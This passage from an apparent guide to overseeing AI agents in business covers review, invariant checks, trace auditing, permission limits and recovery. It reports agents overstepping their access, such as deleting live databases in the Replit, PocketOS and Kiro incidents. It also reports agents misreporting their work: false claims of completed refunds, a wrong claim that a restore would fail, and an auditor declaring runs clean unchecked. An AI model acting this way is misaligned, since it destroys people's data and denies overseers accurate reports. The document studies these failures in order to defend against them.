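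A clearer display can help people find errors faster without making their decisions more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster but were no more accurate overall, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A firm should therefore measure how many errors a new review screen helps people catch, as well as how quickly they work.

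Reviewers should also form their own view before they see the agent's. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. For a discount request, the reviewer could enter the highest discount they would allow before seeing the agent's proposal.

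Experience and time both help reviewers find errors. In the programming study, advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the hidden defects and beginners 16.7%, though each group had only six or seven people. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. A firm that expects a decision in 30 seconds shouldn't count on the reviewer to find subtle errors.

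Rare errors are also harder to catch, because people who seldom see one stop expecting it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes students who missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells in a set of images when only 10% of the images showed one. In a field experiment with 290 people, the researchers mixed in images with known answers and told participants whether they had been right. Raising the share of cancerous cells among these images from 20% to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms. A firm can do something similar by planting requests that it knows to be wrong, making sure that nobody can send them by accident, and telling the reviewer each time whether they judged the request correctly. This also measures the share of errors the reviewer catches, which the firm needs to know to decide whether the review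 is worth doing.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to act. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) lists four requirements for effective oversight: knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, having control over it, and being able to intervene in time. Without them, the reviewer mainly takes the blame for failures that other people caused.

### When a check is worth its cost

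A check is worthwhile if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose 2% of results are wrong, each uncaught error costs the firm $500, and a check catches 80% of the errors. The check then saves an average of 2% × 80% × $500 = $8 per result. If each check costs $5, the firm gains $3 per result. If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers and catches only 13.6% of the errors, the saving falls to $1.36, and the firm loses an average of $3.64 per result.

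The loss in this formula is what the firm saves by catching the error at that point, minus the cost of correcting it. That is why the four-minute review of the sales agent's quotes stopped being worth its cost at an error rate of about 2%. False alarms add to the cost of a check, and errors that a later check would catch anyway don't count toward the benefit of this one.

A second check has fewer errors left to find, because only 0.4% of the results are still wrong after the first. An independent check that also catches 80% would save another $1.60, less than its $5 cost. In Singh and Pawar's test, the later gates caught only about 6% of the wrong figures that the first gate had missed. At that rate, the second check would save 12 cents.

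Checking a shared source is usually much better value, because one error there can affect hundreds of results. In the invented firm, a wrong discount limit costs $50,000 over 20 working days. If there is a 5% chance each month that the limit is wrong, a check that catches 80% of such errors before any agent uses them saves $2,000 a month on average, and the fifteen minutes it takes a colleague costs $15.

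The rule uses averages, so it suits losses the firm can absorb. If a single error could put the firm out of business, a check may be sensible even when it costs more than it saves on average.

Firms also don't have to review every case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. The second system probably needed less review because it was better at indicating which cases were doubtful.

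### Gates in the discount workflow

The invented firm needs most of its gates just before information changes form or leaves the company.

| Point in the workflow | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new limit takes effect | A second person in finance compares the entry with the written decision | The owner corrects the entry before it takes effect |
| Before a customer's request enters the customer record | A model compares the discount and its approval status with the transcript of the call | The agent corrects the record |
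| When finance receives a request for an exception | Software compares the finance agent's restatement with the source of record | The request goes back to sales |
| Before a quote goes out | The sending tool compares the discount with the current limit and any approved exception | The tool refuses to send the quote |
| Before managers receive the forecast | Software recalculates the totals from the quotes | The forecast remains a draft |

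The second gate corresponds to Singh and Pawar's first gate. It compares a summary with the call while the customer's words are still easy to find, before the sales manager's "inclined to agree" can turn into "approved". The firm doesn't need a gate that only reviews the wording of the final email, because a false approval would read just like a real one there.

A person needs to decide only the exceptions. If there are ten quotes a day and one asks for more than 10% off, the pricing manager sees one request instead of ten. The request could read, "This quote gives the customer 15% off, which is $500 more than the limit allows. The sales manager supports it, but nobody has approved it." The request links to the call. Once a week, the firm plants a request with a mistake in it, such as an approval that belongs to another customer.

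These gates don't check whether a permitted discount was necessary. The sending tool will accept 10% off for a customer who only wanted a figure for next year's budget. To catch that, a salesperson has to read the quote and the request together, which costs about $4 per quote. The firm should keep this review when it first installs the gates and count the errors the salesperson finds. Once the salesperson is reliably catching errors planted as a test, and fewer than about 2% of quotes are wrong, the firm can stop reviewing every quote.

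## Finding errors that nobody has reported

The gates in the discount workflow stop errors that the firm anticipated. Other errors get through, and some go unreported for weeks. In a *silent failure*, the agent marks the task complete and no system raises an error, but the result is wrong.

Suppose the invented firm's finance agent is forecasting next quarter's renewals. It queries the customer database for active contracts that end in that quarter, but it filters on "state" when the field is named "status". The database ignores the unrecognized filter and returns all 90 contracts instead of the 75 active ones. At $9,000 each, the forecast comes to $810,000 instead of $675,000, and nothing in the database's reply looks unusual.

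Real systems often return wrong results without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a normal success code and a wrong result for at least one of these requests. In the worst case, the count returned was 691 times too high.

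Agents can also claim to have finished work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success* and examines 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs (36% of failures and 6% of all runs), the agent claimed to have completed something, such as a refund, that it hadn't. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the independent check may not explain the whole gap.

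Silent failures can last for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 of them over eight weeks in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error page ended up among the stored news items, and the model turned it into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the failures. These figures come from one operator's system and exclude failures that nobody has found yet, some of which may have lasted longer.

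### What to record

Someone who finds a wrong forecast weeks later can explain it only if the firm kept the right records.

| Record | What it would show about the forecast |
|---|---|
| Instructions, model version and full context at each step | Whether the agent had the correct field name |
| Each source, with its version | Which edition of the database guide the agent read |
| Each tool call, with the exact request and reply | The filter "state" and the count of 90 |
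| Each change, with the values before and after | What the forecast said before the agent updated it |
| The person the agent acted for, and any approvals | Whose access rights applied and who asked for the figure |

Many logs keep only what each agent produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the missing information matters, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An AI investigator found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with complete traces, but only 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the general description of the system. In the forecast example, a log of outputs would contain "90 renewals", which looks normal.

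Storing traces costs less than paying people to read them. The first 150 traces that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* averaged more than 15,000 lines each, or about 1.2 megabytes at 80 characters a line. At that size, traces for ten quotes a day would take up about 3 gigabytes a year, and a company with 10,000 runs a day would need about 3 terabytes a year.

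Privacy is harder to manage. A complete trace contains a copy of every customer email, contract and salary that the agent read, and the people who investigate errors may have no right to see them. If the source keeps old versions of a document, the log can store the document's identifier and version instead of its text. Otherwise, the log has to include the passage itself. The firm should also restrict who can open traces and set a date for deleting them that isn't too early. With a 30-day limit, the operator of Wu's system would have lost the traces from the start of the 60-day failure.

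### Facts that must hold across systems

An *invariant* is a fact that must be true if everything is working. Software can test invariants on every record each night using very little computing power.

| Invariant | An error it would expose |
|---|---|
| No quote exceeds the discount limit in force on its date, unless the customer has an approved exception | A quote that someone sent without using the sending tool |
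| Every refund promised in an email has a matching payment | A refund that the support agent claimed but never made |
| The total of new invoices equals the total of newly accepted quotes | A price that changed between sales and finance |
| Active and canceled contracts add up to all the contracts ending in the quarter | A filter that the database ignored |

The last invariant is an example of the main check that Dip and colleagues use. For any two conditions A and B,

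count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

With the correct field name, the database returns 75 active and 15 canceled contracts, which add up to the total of 90. With the wrong name, it ignores the filter and returns all 90 contracts both times. The sum is then 180, so the software can detect the error without having the right answer. A simpler check is to change the value in the filter and see whether the count changes. This caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the tests on public databases.

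Telling an agent that an invariant has failed isn't enough. Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models counting tasks with faulty tools. Without a check, the agents gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. A warning that the count had failed a check reduced this only to 70.1%, while withholding the count reduced it to 1.7%. With three GPT-5.6 models, withholding the count cut wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5%. When the count was withheld, the agents mostly answered that they couldn't determine the number, so a person still had to find it.

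Advani had five models read agents' traces and judge whether each agent had succeeded, using several prompts. On the customer-service runs, none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple program that learned from word frequencies in labeled runs scored 0.83. The judges were all older models, and current ones may do better. But a firm doesn't need either method if it can look up the refund in its payment system.

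Invariants can miss errors. For example, if sales and finance use the same outdated price, their totals will still match. Invariants also catch only the kinds of errors that someone thought to check for. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, the existing checks had prevented none of them, while checks based on past incidents blocked 87% of repeats. The first result is partly due to how Wu chose the cases, since a failure that a check had prevented would never have become an incident.

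A check can also fail silently. In the same system, 67 checks had run for months without testing anything. So the firm should occasionally add a quote with a 25% discount to a test copy of its records and confirm that the alarm goes off.

### Sampling finished work

Reading a random sample can turn up errors that no invariant covers. If a share p of all cases is wrong, the chance that a sample of n cases contains at least one error is

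1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing an error.

| True error rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Working days to collect them, at ten quotes a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 |
| 5% | 59 | 6 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

If a sample of 300 cases contains no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. For any sample without errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly this upper limit. If the 300 cases contain three errors instead, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

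All this assumes that the reviewer notices every error. A reviewer who catches 80% of them needs about 375 cases instead of 300, and one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would need about 2,200. Reviewing 300 quotes at four minutes each takes 20 hours and costs $1,200. The reviewer also has to check prices and limits against the source of record, not the page the agent cites.

The firm will find errors sooner if it spreads its sample over the month. If the old discount page comes back into use and affects every quote, a colleague who checks one quote a day will find the problem on the first day, while a colleague who checks 20 at the end of the month will find it after 200 have gone out. The firm can also check more of its riskiest work, such as multi-year contracts, but it should count those cases separately. Otherwise its estimate of the overall error rate will be too high.

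Capital One, an American bank, uses evidence that is easier to collect. A group of agents summarizes customers' histories for its service staff, and the bank tracks how often staff edit the summaries (Doerrfeld, 2026, *Inside Capital One's multi-agent system*). Staff have to read the summaries anyway, so the tracking takes almost no extra work. The bank has cut the edit rate by about 80%.

However, a lower edit rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Staff may edit less because the summaries are better or because they have started to trust them and read less closely. They are also unlikely to notice a fact that a summary leaves out. A bank could tell these explanations apart by comparing a random sample of unedited summaries with the original records. The 80% figure also doesn't show how often staff edit summaries, since the rate could have fallen from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%.

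### Repeating known tasks on a schedule

Errors in a sample can increase just because customers made harder requests that week. Rerunning the same tasks keeps the difficulty constant. The invented firm could keep 20 requests from its reliability test and run each five times.

Suppose the agent normally gets 95 of these 100 runs right. If the errors are independent, eight or more runs will go wrong by chance about one time in eight, so the firm shouldn't react to eight errors. Twelve or more will go wrong only about once in 230 tests, so 12 is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. Something has probably also changed if the agent passed a task five times out of five for months and now fails it every time.

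To find out what changed, the firm can run the tasks with both frozen and current copies of the documents and tools. If the results get worse with both, the model is the likely cause, since its provider may have updated it. If they get worse only with the current copies, a document or tool has changed. This test should catch changes like the one in Mem0, the memory system that, between two releases, lost its step for replacing old facts.

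The firm also has to keep the answer key up to date. After the discount limit falls to 10%, a key that still allows 20% will mark correct quotes as wrong. A test of 100 runs costs $100 at $1 a run, so testing every night would use up most of what the agent saves. It is more sensible to test weekly with the current documents, and again after every announced change. The firm needs the frozen copies only when the results get worse.

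### Tracing a wrong result to its source

Once someone has found a wrong result, the trace can show where it came from. For the inflated forecast, the search would go like this:

1. Find the step that wrote the wrong value. The agent wrote $810,000 in the last step.
2. Check whether that step's inputs were already wrong. Multiplying 90 contracts by $9,000 does give $810,000, so the arithmetic is right and the count is wrong.
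3. Go to the step that produced the wrong input, and repeat. The count came from a database query with the filter "state". The guide in the agent's context gives the name as "status", so the error entered here.
4. Correct that step, rerun the task from there several times, and compare the results with unchanged reruns, as in the add-and-rerun test.
5. Look for a later step that should have caught the error.

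If the guide had the wrong field name, the search would end there instead, and other agents might have used the same name.

Starting in the middle of a long trace is quicker. If the wrong count is already there, the error came earlier; otherwise, it came later. Halving the remaining steps this way finds the error in a 40-step trace within six checks, provided the error stays visible after it enters.

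Researchers disagree about which step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. For the forecast, that is the database query. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later step if its job was to catch the mistake and it didn't. If the firm had a second agent to verify the count, they would blame that agent. A firm should fix both the query, so that the agent stops misnaming fields, and the check, so that it catches wrong counts that have other causes.

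### How well AI can find the faulty step

Much of the research on this problem starts from two projects from 2025. In one, Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used traces of seven multi-agent systems to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, poor coordination between agents, and poor checking of the result. Examples include ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Annotators who used the list agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published collection has 1,642 traces, most of them labeled by a language model. Ma and colleagues later found that 105 of the traces were exact duplicates.

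A list like this helps a firm count its errors by kind and decide what to fix first. But MAST was built for agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* adds failures that arise when agents keep separate private information, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. In half of the 1,430 traces with a tool or evidence failure in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an agent didn't find the evidence it needed or connected it to the wrong question.

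Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model can locate the decisive error. Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole trace at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time.

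*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models on part of the benchmark. The short traces have about nine steps and the long ones about 29.

| | Right agent, short traces | Right step, short traces | Right agent, long traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
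| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 31% | 20% | 34% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4o, but on long traces they still miss the right step more often than they find it. The differences among the newer models mean little. Judging by the percentages, there were only 28 long traces, so the gap between 25% and 39% is four traces. Identifying the right agent is easier and gives an investigator a place to start reading.

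A model that is often wrong about individual failures can still identify which agent causes the most failures overall, as GPT-4o did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A firm could have a model diagnose its last 50 errors and look for a pattern before trusting any single diagnosis.

Other methods may work better than simply asking a model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, rerunning the task from each suspected step raised accuracy from 30% to 33%. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a small specialized program found the faulty step in Who&When more accurately than methods based on language models, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Zheng and colleagues found that small models often contain information about the faulty step that doesn't reach their answers. A simple classifier that read the internal activity of one such model, Qwen 7B, located the right step in 48% of short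 traces, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. This is mainly an option for firms that run their own models, because those that use a model through a provider usually can't read its internal activity.

### An agent that audits other agents

Who&When starts from runs that have already failed. Ma and colleagues, who built the simulated workflows with overpaid customers and misreported approvals, tested an agent that also has to discover the failure. The auditing agent gets the trace and the company's rules but isn't told what type of failure to look for. It maps which agents, tools and documents interacted, looks for a rule that the workflow broke, and traces the violation back to where it began. For each finding, the agent has to identify that starting point, describe the damage, quote the relevant steps and propose a repair.

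The test used 100 runs. In 44 of them, the failure that the workflow was designed to provoke had occurred.

| Model and instructions | Planted failures found, of 44 | Findings in all 100 runs | Findings whose citations all resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full procedure | 44 | 81 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full procedure | 44 | 85 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6, full procedure | 41 | 73 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, full procedure | 18 | 28 | 21 |
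| GPT-5.6 Sol, plain prompt | 43 | 87 | 42 |

The full procedure hardly changed how many planted failures GPT-5.6 Sol found. Even with the plain prompt, the model reported a risk in all 44 runs, although the scoring software didn't recognize the format in one of them. But the full procedure made the findings easier to check. A citation *resolves* if the cited step exists and the quotation matches it exactly. With the full procedure, the citations resolved for nearly all of the findings, compared with fewer than half with the plain prompt.

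An auditor can quote an agent's steps accurately and still reach the wrong diagnosis. For example, an auditor could quote "90 renewals" from one step and "75 active contracts" from another, and conclude that the finance agent had inflated the forecast, when the 75 contracts actually belonged to a different quarter. Ma and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the cited steps establish the violation and its cause. A firm can automate checking the quotations, but someone has to read the steps and judge whether they support the finding.

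The auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without the planted failure. Those runs could contain other failures, so 59% is not a false-alarm rate. In one of them, payments to the customer stayed below the cap, but an agent with no tool for changing accounts listed a priority-support flag among the benefits it had granted. Another agent then told the customer that the flag was in place, although the account had no record of it.

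Not all 33 cases are confirmed. Ma and colleagues present four that they checked against the original records, chosen because the evidence was easy to follow. GPT-5 mini judged all 37 findings it reviewed from these runs to be supported, but it could make the same mistakes as the auditor. Nearly half of the 33 runs came from the contract workflow, where the auditor reported a problem in all 16 runs without the planted failure. To measure false alarms, people would have to examine a set of runs closely enough to know that some contain no errors.

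The auditor found all 44 planted failures, but that doesn't show how many unknown ones it would miss. In a further test on 100 traces from the MAST collection, it reported a problem in 29, and all its citations resolved. The researchers didn't compare its findings with the collection's labels, so the other 71 traces may still contain errors.

An auditor can fail silently too. Grok 4.20 Reasoning often started to inspect the records, then declared the run clean before the results of its inspection arrived. Yet its reports were almost always in the correct format. A firm should therefore include a few runs with known errors in every batch, and distrust the auditor's clean reports if it misses those errors.

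Each audit with GPT-5.6 Sol took about seven minutes and 304,000 input tokens. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, that is about $1.50, more than it costs to have the sales agent write a quote. The invented firm could use the auditor only on runs that break an invariant and on a small random sample of the rest.

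## Limiting the damage and undoing it

In April 2026, an agent deleted a database in nine seconds. An audit that takes seven minutes would be too slow to stop such a deletion. The limits a firm sets before an agent starts mostly determine how much harm the agent can do before anyone notices.

### Limits to set in advance

| Limit | Setting for the sales agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | It can read prices and create quotes, but can't edit the price list or delete customer records | A person has to handle every task outside the list |
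| Cap on the number of actions | Ten quotes, then a person must review them before it sends more | Urgent quotes wait if nobody is free |
| Cap on value | $12,000 in total discounts a day | A few large orders can stop the agent for no good reason |
| Release to one team first | Two of the firm's ten daily quotes | The other teams wait for the benefit |
| Drafts instead of irreversible actions | A salesperson sends every contract | About four minutes of work, and a delay for the customer |
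| Stop control with a named owner | The sales operations manager or a deputy can suspend the agent's account | Correct work stops too, and one of the two must always be reachable |

Software has to enforce these limits, because an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. Narrow permissions are the hardest to maintain. When the agent gets an unexpected task, someone in a hurry may grant it far more access than the task needs.

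Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends reliability thresholds for moving an agent from testing to real work that depend on what the agent will do. If the invented firm starts with one team, leaving out eight quotes a day costs it up to $152 a day, because an unattended agent that makes no errors saves $19 a quote. Rare errors also take longer to appear. At two quotes a day, the firm needs 150 working days instead of 30 for a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects 1% of quotes.

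The owner of the stop control shouldn't need proof of an error before using it. Stopping the sales agent for a day loses at most $190 in savings, while a day of quotes at the wrong discount costs $2,500 on average. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the whole day's quotes are wrong is more than about 8%.

### Five days at the wrong discount

Suppose the agent starts relying on the old wiki page on Monday morning, and the firm hasn't yet installed the check in its sending tool. Over five working days, the agent sends 50 quotes, each $1,000 too low. If every customer accepts, the firm loses $50,000.

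| Limit in place | Wrong quotes | Loss if all customers accept | Loss if one in four accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $50,000 | $12,500 |
| Ten unreviewed quotes | 10 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Nightly invariant check | 10 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| $12,000 in discounts a day | 6 | $6,000 | $1,500 |
| One team only, two quotes a day | 10 | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| One team only, with the nightly check | 2 | $2,000 | $500 |

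The cap on value stops the agent soonest because each wrong quote uses $2,000 of the allowance instead of $1,000. The cap works only if reaching it alerts someone. If the allowance resets each morning without an alert, the agent sends six more wrong quotes on Tuesday.

The cap of ten quotes and the nightly check give the same result only because the agent sends ten quotes a day. At 100 a day, the nightly check would find the error after 100 wrong quotes, with $100,000 at stake, while the cap would still stop the agent after ten. But the cap would interrupt the work ten times a day. Both work only if they compare the quotes with the current limit, not the old page.

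### Agents that deleted live systems

In mid-December 2025, a service that Amazon's cloud customers use to see their spending went down in part of mainland China. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers also hadn't needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

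Amazon disputes this account. It says the interruption was brief, was caused by "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI, and could have resulted from any developer tool or manual action. It received no customer inquiries about it, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Both accounts, however, describe an agent with more access than it should have had.

Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent, even though a freeze on all changes was supposed to be in force. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he restored it anyway, as Fortune (2025) reports. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating test databases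 from live ones, improving its restore function and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The nine-second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Leib (2026) gives the founder's account in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when a login failed, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. That volume held the live database, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

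Railway, the company that hosted the data, restored it from backups. Its employee Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave access to the whole account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those deletions.

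Similar reports have continued. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged deletion by the coding agent Claude Code. Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (October 2026) reports that an agent deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

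News stories can't show how often agents delete things by mistake, but these incidents help in comparing the limits. A stop control would have been too slow at PocketOS, and probably in the 103-second case. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, and a delay before deletion becomes permanent would have made it easy to undo. The delay takes up some storage, and a customer who asks a firm to erase personal data has to wait two days longer. Lemkin's experience is also a reason for a person to test the restore function in advance rather than ask the agent whether it works.

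### Recovering step by step

Someone should confirm that a result is wrong before undoing it, particularly if an agent will do the repairs. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests what agents do when a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. In one task, a bank transfer is valid, and the test records whether the agent reverses it and sends a replacement to an unverified account. In another, an agent that accepts the accusation can delete a valid reminder and publish a false cancellation.

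Suppose the invented firm discovers on Friday evening that all 50 of the week's quotes gave 20% off, and that 12 customers have accepted. It would recover in this order:

1. Stop the agent. The owner suspends its account, cancels its scheduled runs and holds any quotes that haven't gone out.
2. Correct the source. The pricing manager replaces the old page with a link to the current limit. If the firm repaired the records first, the next run could put the error back.
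3. Follow the provenance forward. The firm searches the traces for every run that read the old page, then looks for records and messages that used the results. It finds the 50 quotes, 12 invoices, five replies from the support agent and one sales forecast.
4. Reverse or compensate. Finance recalculates the forecast and deletes draft invoices. Quotes and invoices that customers already have need a compensating action, such as a corrected quote.
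5. Tell those affected. Each customer gets one message with the correct price, what the firm will do about the old one and whom to call. Sales, finance and support get the full list.
6. Restart on a small share of the work. The agent writes two quotes a day for one team, and a salesperson reviews them all.

The order can change if waiting would do more harm. If a customer is about to sign, a salesperson should call right after the agent stops.

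The search in the third step should use the page's identifier and version, because a later record may contain only the final price. The search will still miss people who read the page themselves, so the firm should also compare every quote from that week, whoever wrote it, with the correct limit.

In the fourth step, the firm must decide whether to withdraw the 38 quotes that customers haven't accepted. Suppose it earns $3,000 on an order at the wrong price and $4,000 at the right one. If the customers would all have bought at the wrong price, replacing their quotes with correct ones earns more only if fewer than one in four then decides not to buy. The firm might honor the wrong price for the customers it most wants to keep and correct the other quotes.

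Agents can finish the main repair and leave smaller problems behind. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a task based on a real failure at a university computing center, with 15 checks of the result. Some agents repaired the main fault but made another server unreachable. The better attempts passed 14 checks but left a marker showing that the incident was still open. One attempt by Grok 4.5 passed all 15, but no agent did so in all three of its attempts. In the invented firm, a leftover might be a promise of the old price in a support ticket.

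### What to tell the agent when it restarts

An agent that resumes a half-finished task needs an accurate account of what went wrong. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, and had two other models continue from that point. They measured how many of the next few items the models got right.

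A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, from 51% with an empty note of the same length. In another condition, the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent saving the correct value, but left the wrong value in place. The share fell from 50% to 44%, although the models could see the correct value in the history.

A second experiment varied whether a database change had happened and whether a message reported success or failure. When the change had not happened, reporting success rather than failure lowered the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When the change had happened, reporting success raised the rate from 38% to 49%. So the firm shouldn't tidy up the agent's history to make it less confusing unless it has also corrected the records. A short note such as "The quote to this customer gave 20% off by mistake and has not been corrected"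 is safer.

### Transactions and operations that are safe to repeat

Some systems can undo an incomplete change automatically. A database can group several changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the connection fails after the finance agent creates an invoice but before it updates the customer's balance, the database discards the invoice. But a transaction normally covers only changes inside the database, so it can't recall an email or a payment that went through another company's system.

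Repeating an action that seems to have failed can cause a different problem. Suppose the support agent credits a customer $500 but the confirmation gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer may receive $1,000. An operation is *idempotent*, or safe to repeat, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a discount to 10% is safe to repeat, but taking another $1,000 off lowers the price again each time. A payment becomes safe to repeat if it has a unique key, every retry uses the same key, and the payment system ignores requests whose key it has already processed.

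*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a tool call fails at different moments. The results here are for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four workflows, and include only cases that the agent could complete when nothing failed.

| When the fault occurs | Recovery with plain retries | With keys | With a check before each retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anything changes | 77% | 77% | 77% |
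| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, with the confirmation lost | 43% | 46% | 75% |

The keys made little difference because none of these four systems recognized them. The full test covered 12 workflows, including subscription renewals and wire transfers, and only three of their systems recognized the keys. With plain retries, lost confirmations led to duplicate actions in 58% of runs, and adding keys raised recovery only from 21% to 33%. When the researchers made all 12 systems recognize the keys, recovery rose to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. The retries were partly automatic, so the models' judgment doesn't fully explain the duplicates.

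Keys don't help when a change stops halfway. In one workflow, an interrupted operation left a lock file that blocked every further attempt until someone removed it. Keys can also block legitimate requests. In *UndoBench*, two identical requests within a task get the same key. If a customer is owed two $500 credits for two late deliveries, a system that works this way would pay only one, so the key should include the delivery number.

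### Sagas and compensating actions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a method for work that spans several transactions, and agent researchers now use it. A *saga* is a sequence of transactions with a guarantee that either all of them finish or compensating transactions make up for the ones that finished. In the invented firm, a sale could be a saga with four steps.

| Step | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
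|---|---|---|
| 1. Email the quote | Send a correction | The customer has read the first quote |
| 2. Create the order | Cancel it | A canceled order in the records |
| 3. Send the invoice | Issue a credit note | Two extra documents in the customer's accounts |
| 4. Collect the payment | Refund it | The customer was without the money for a few days |

The compensating actions run in reverse order, starting with the refund, because later steps depend on earlier ones. While the saga is running, other agents can see its unfinished results. The weekly forecast might count an order that finance cancels an hour later, and the saga won't correct the forecast unless someone has added a step to do so.

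A firm can only compensate for a sent email, not undo it, because it doesn't control the recipient's copy or memory of it. If the email quoted a price to a customer, the customer may already have told a manager or turned down a competitor. A signed contract also gives the customer rights that the firm usually can't cancel alone, so the firm has to negotiate a change, rely on a legal ground for ending the contract, or deliver at the agreed price. If a compensating action fails, for instance because the customer's card has expired, a person has to take over.

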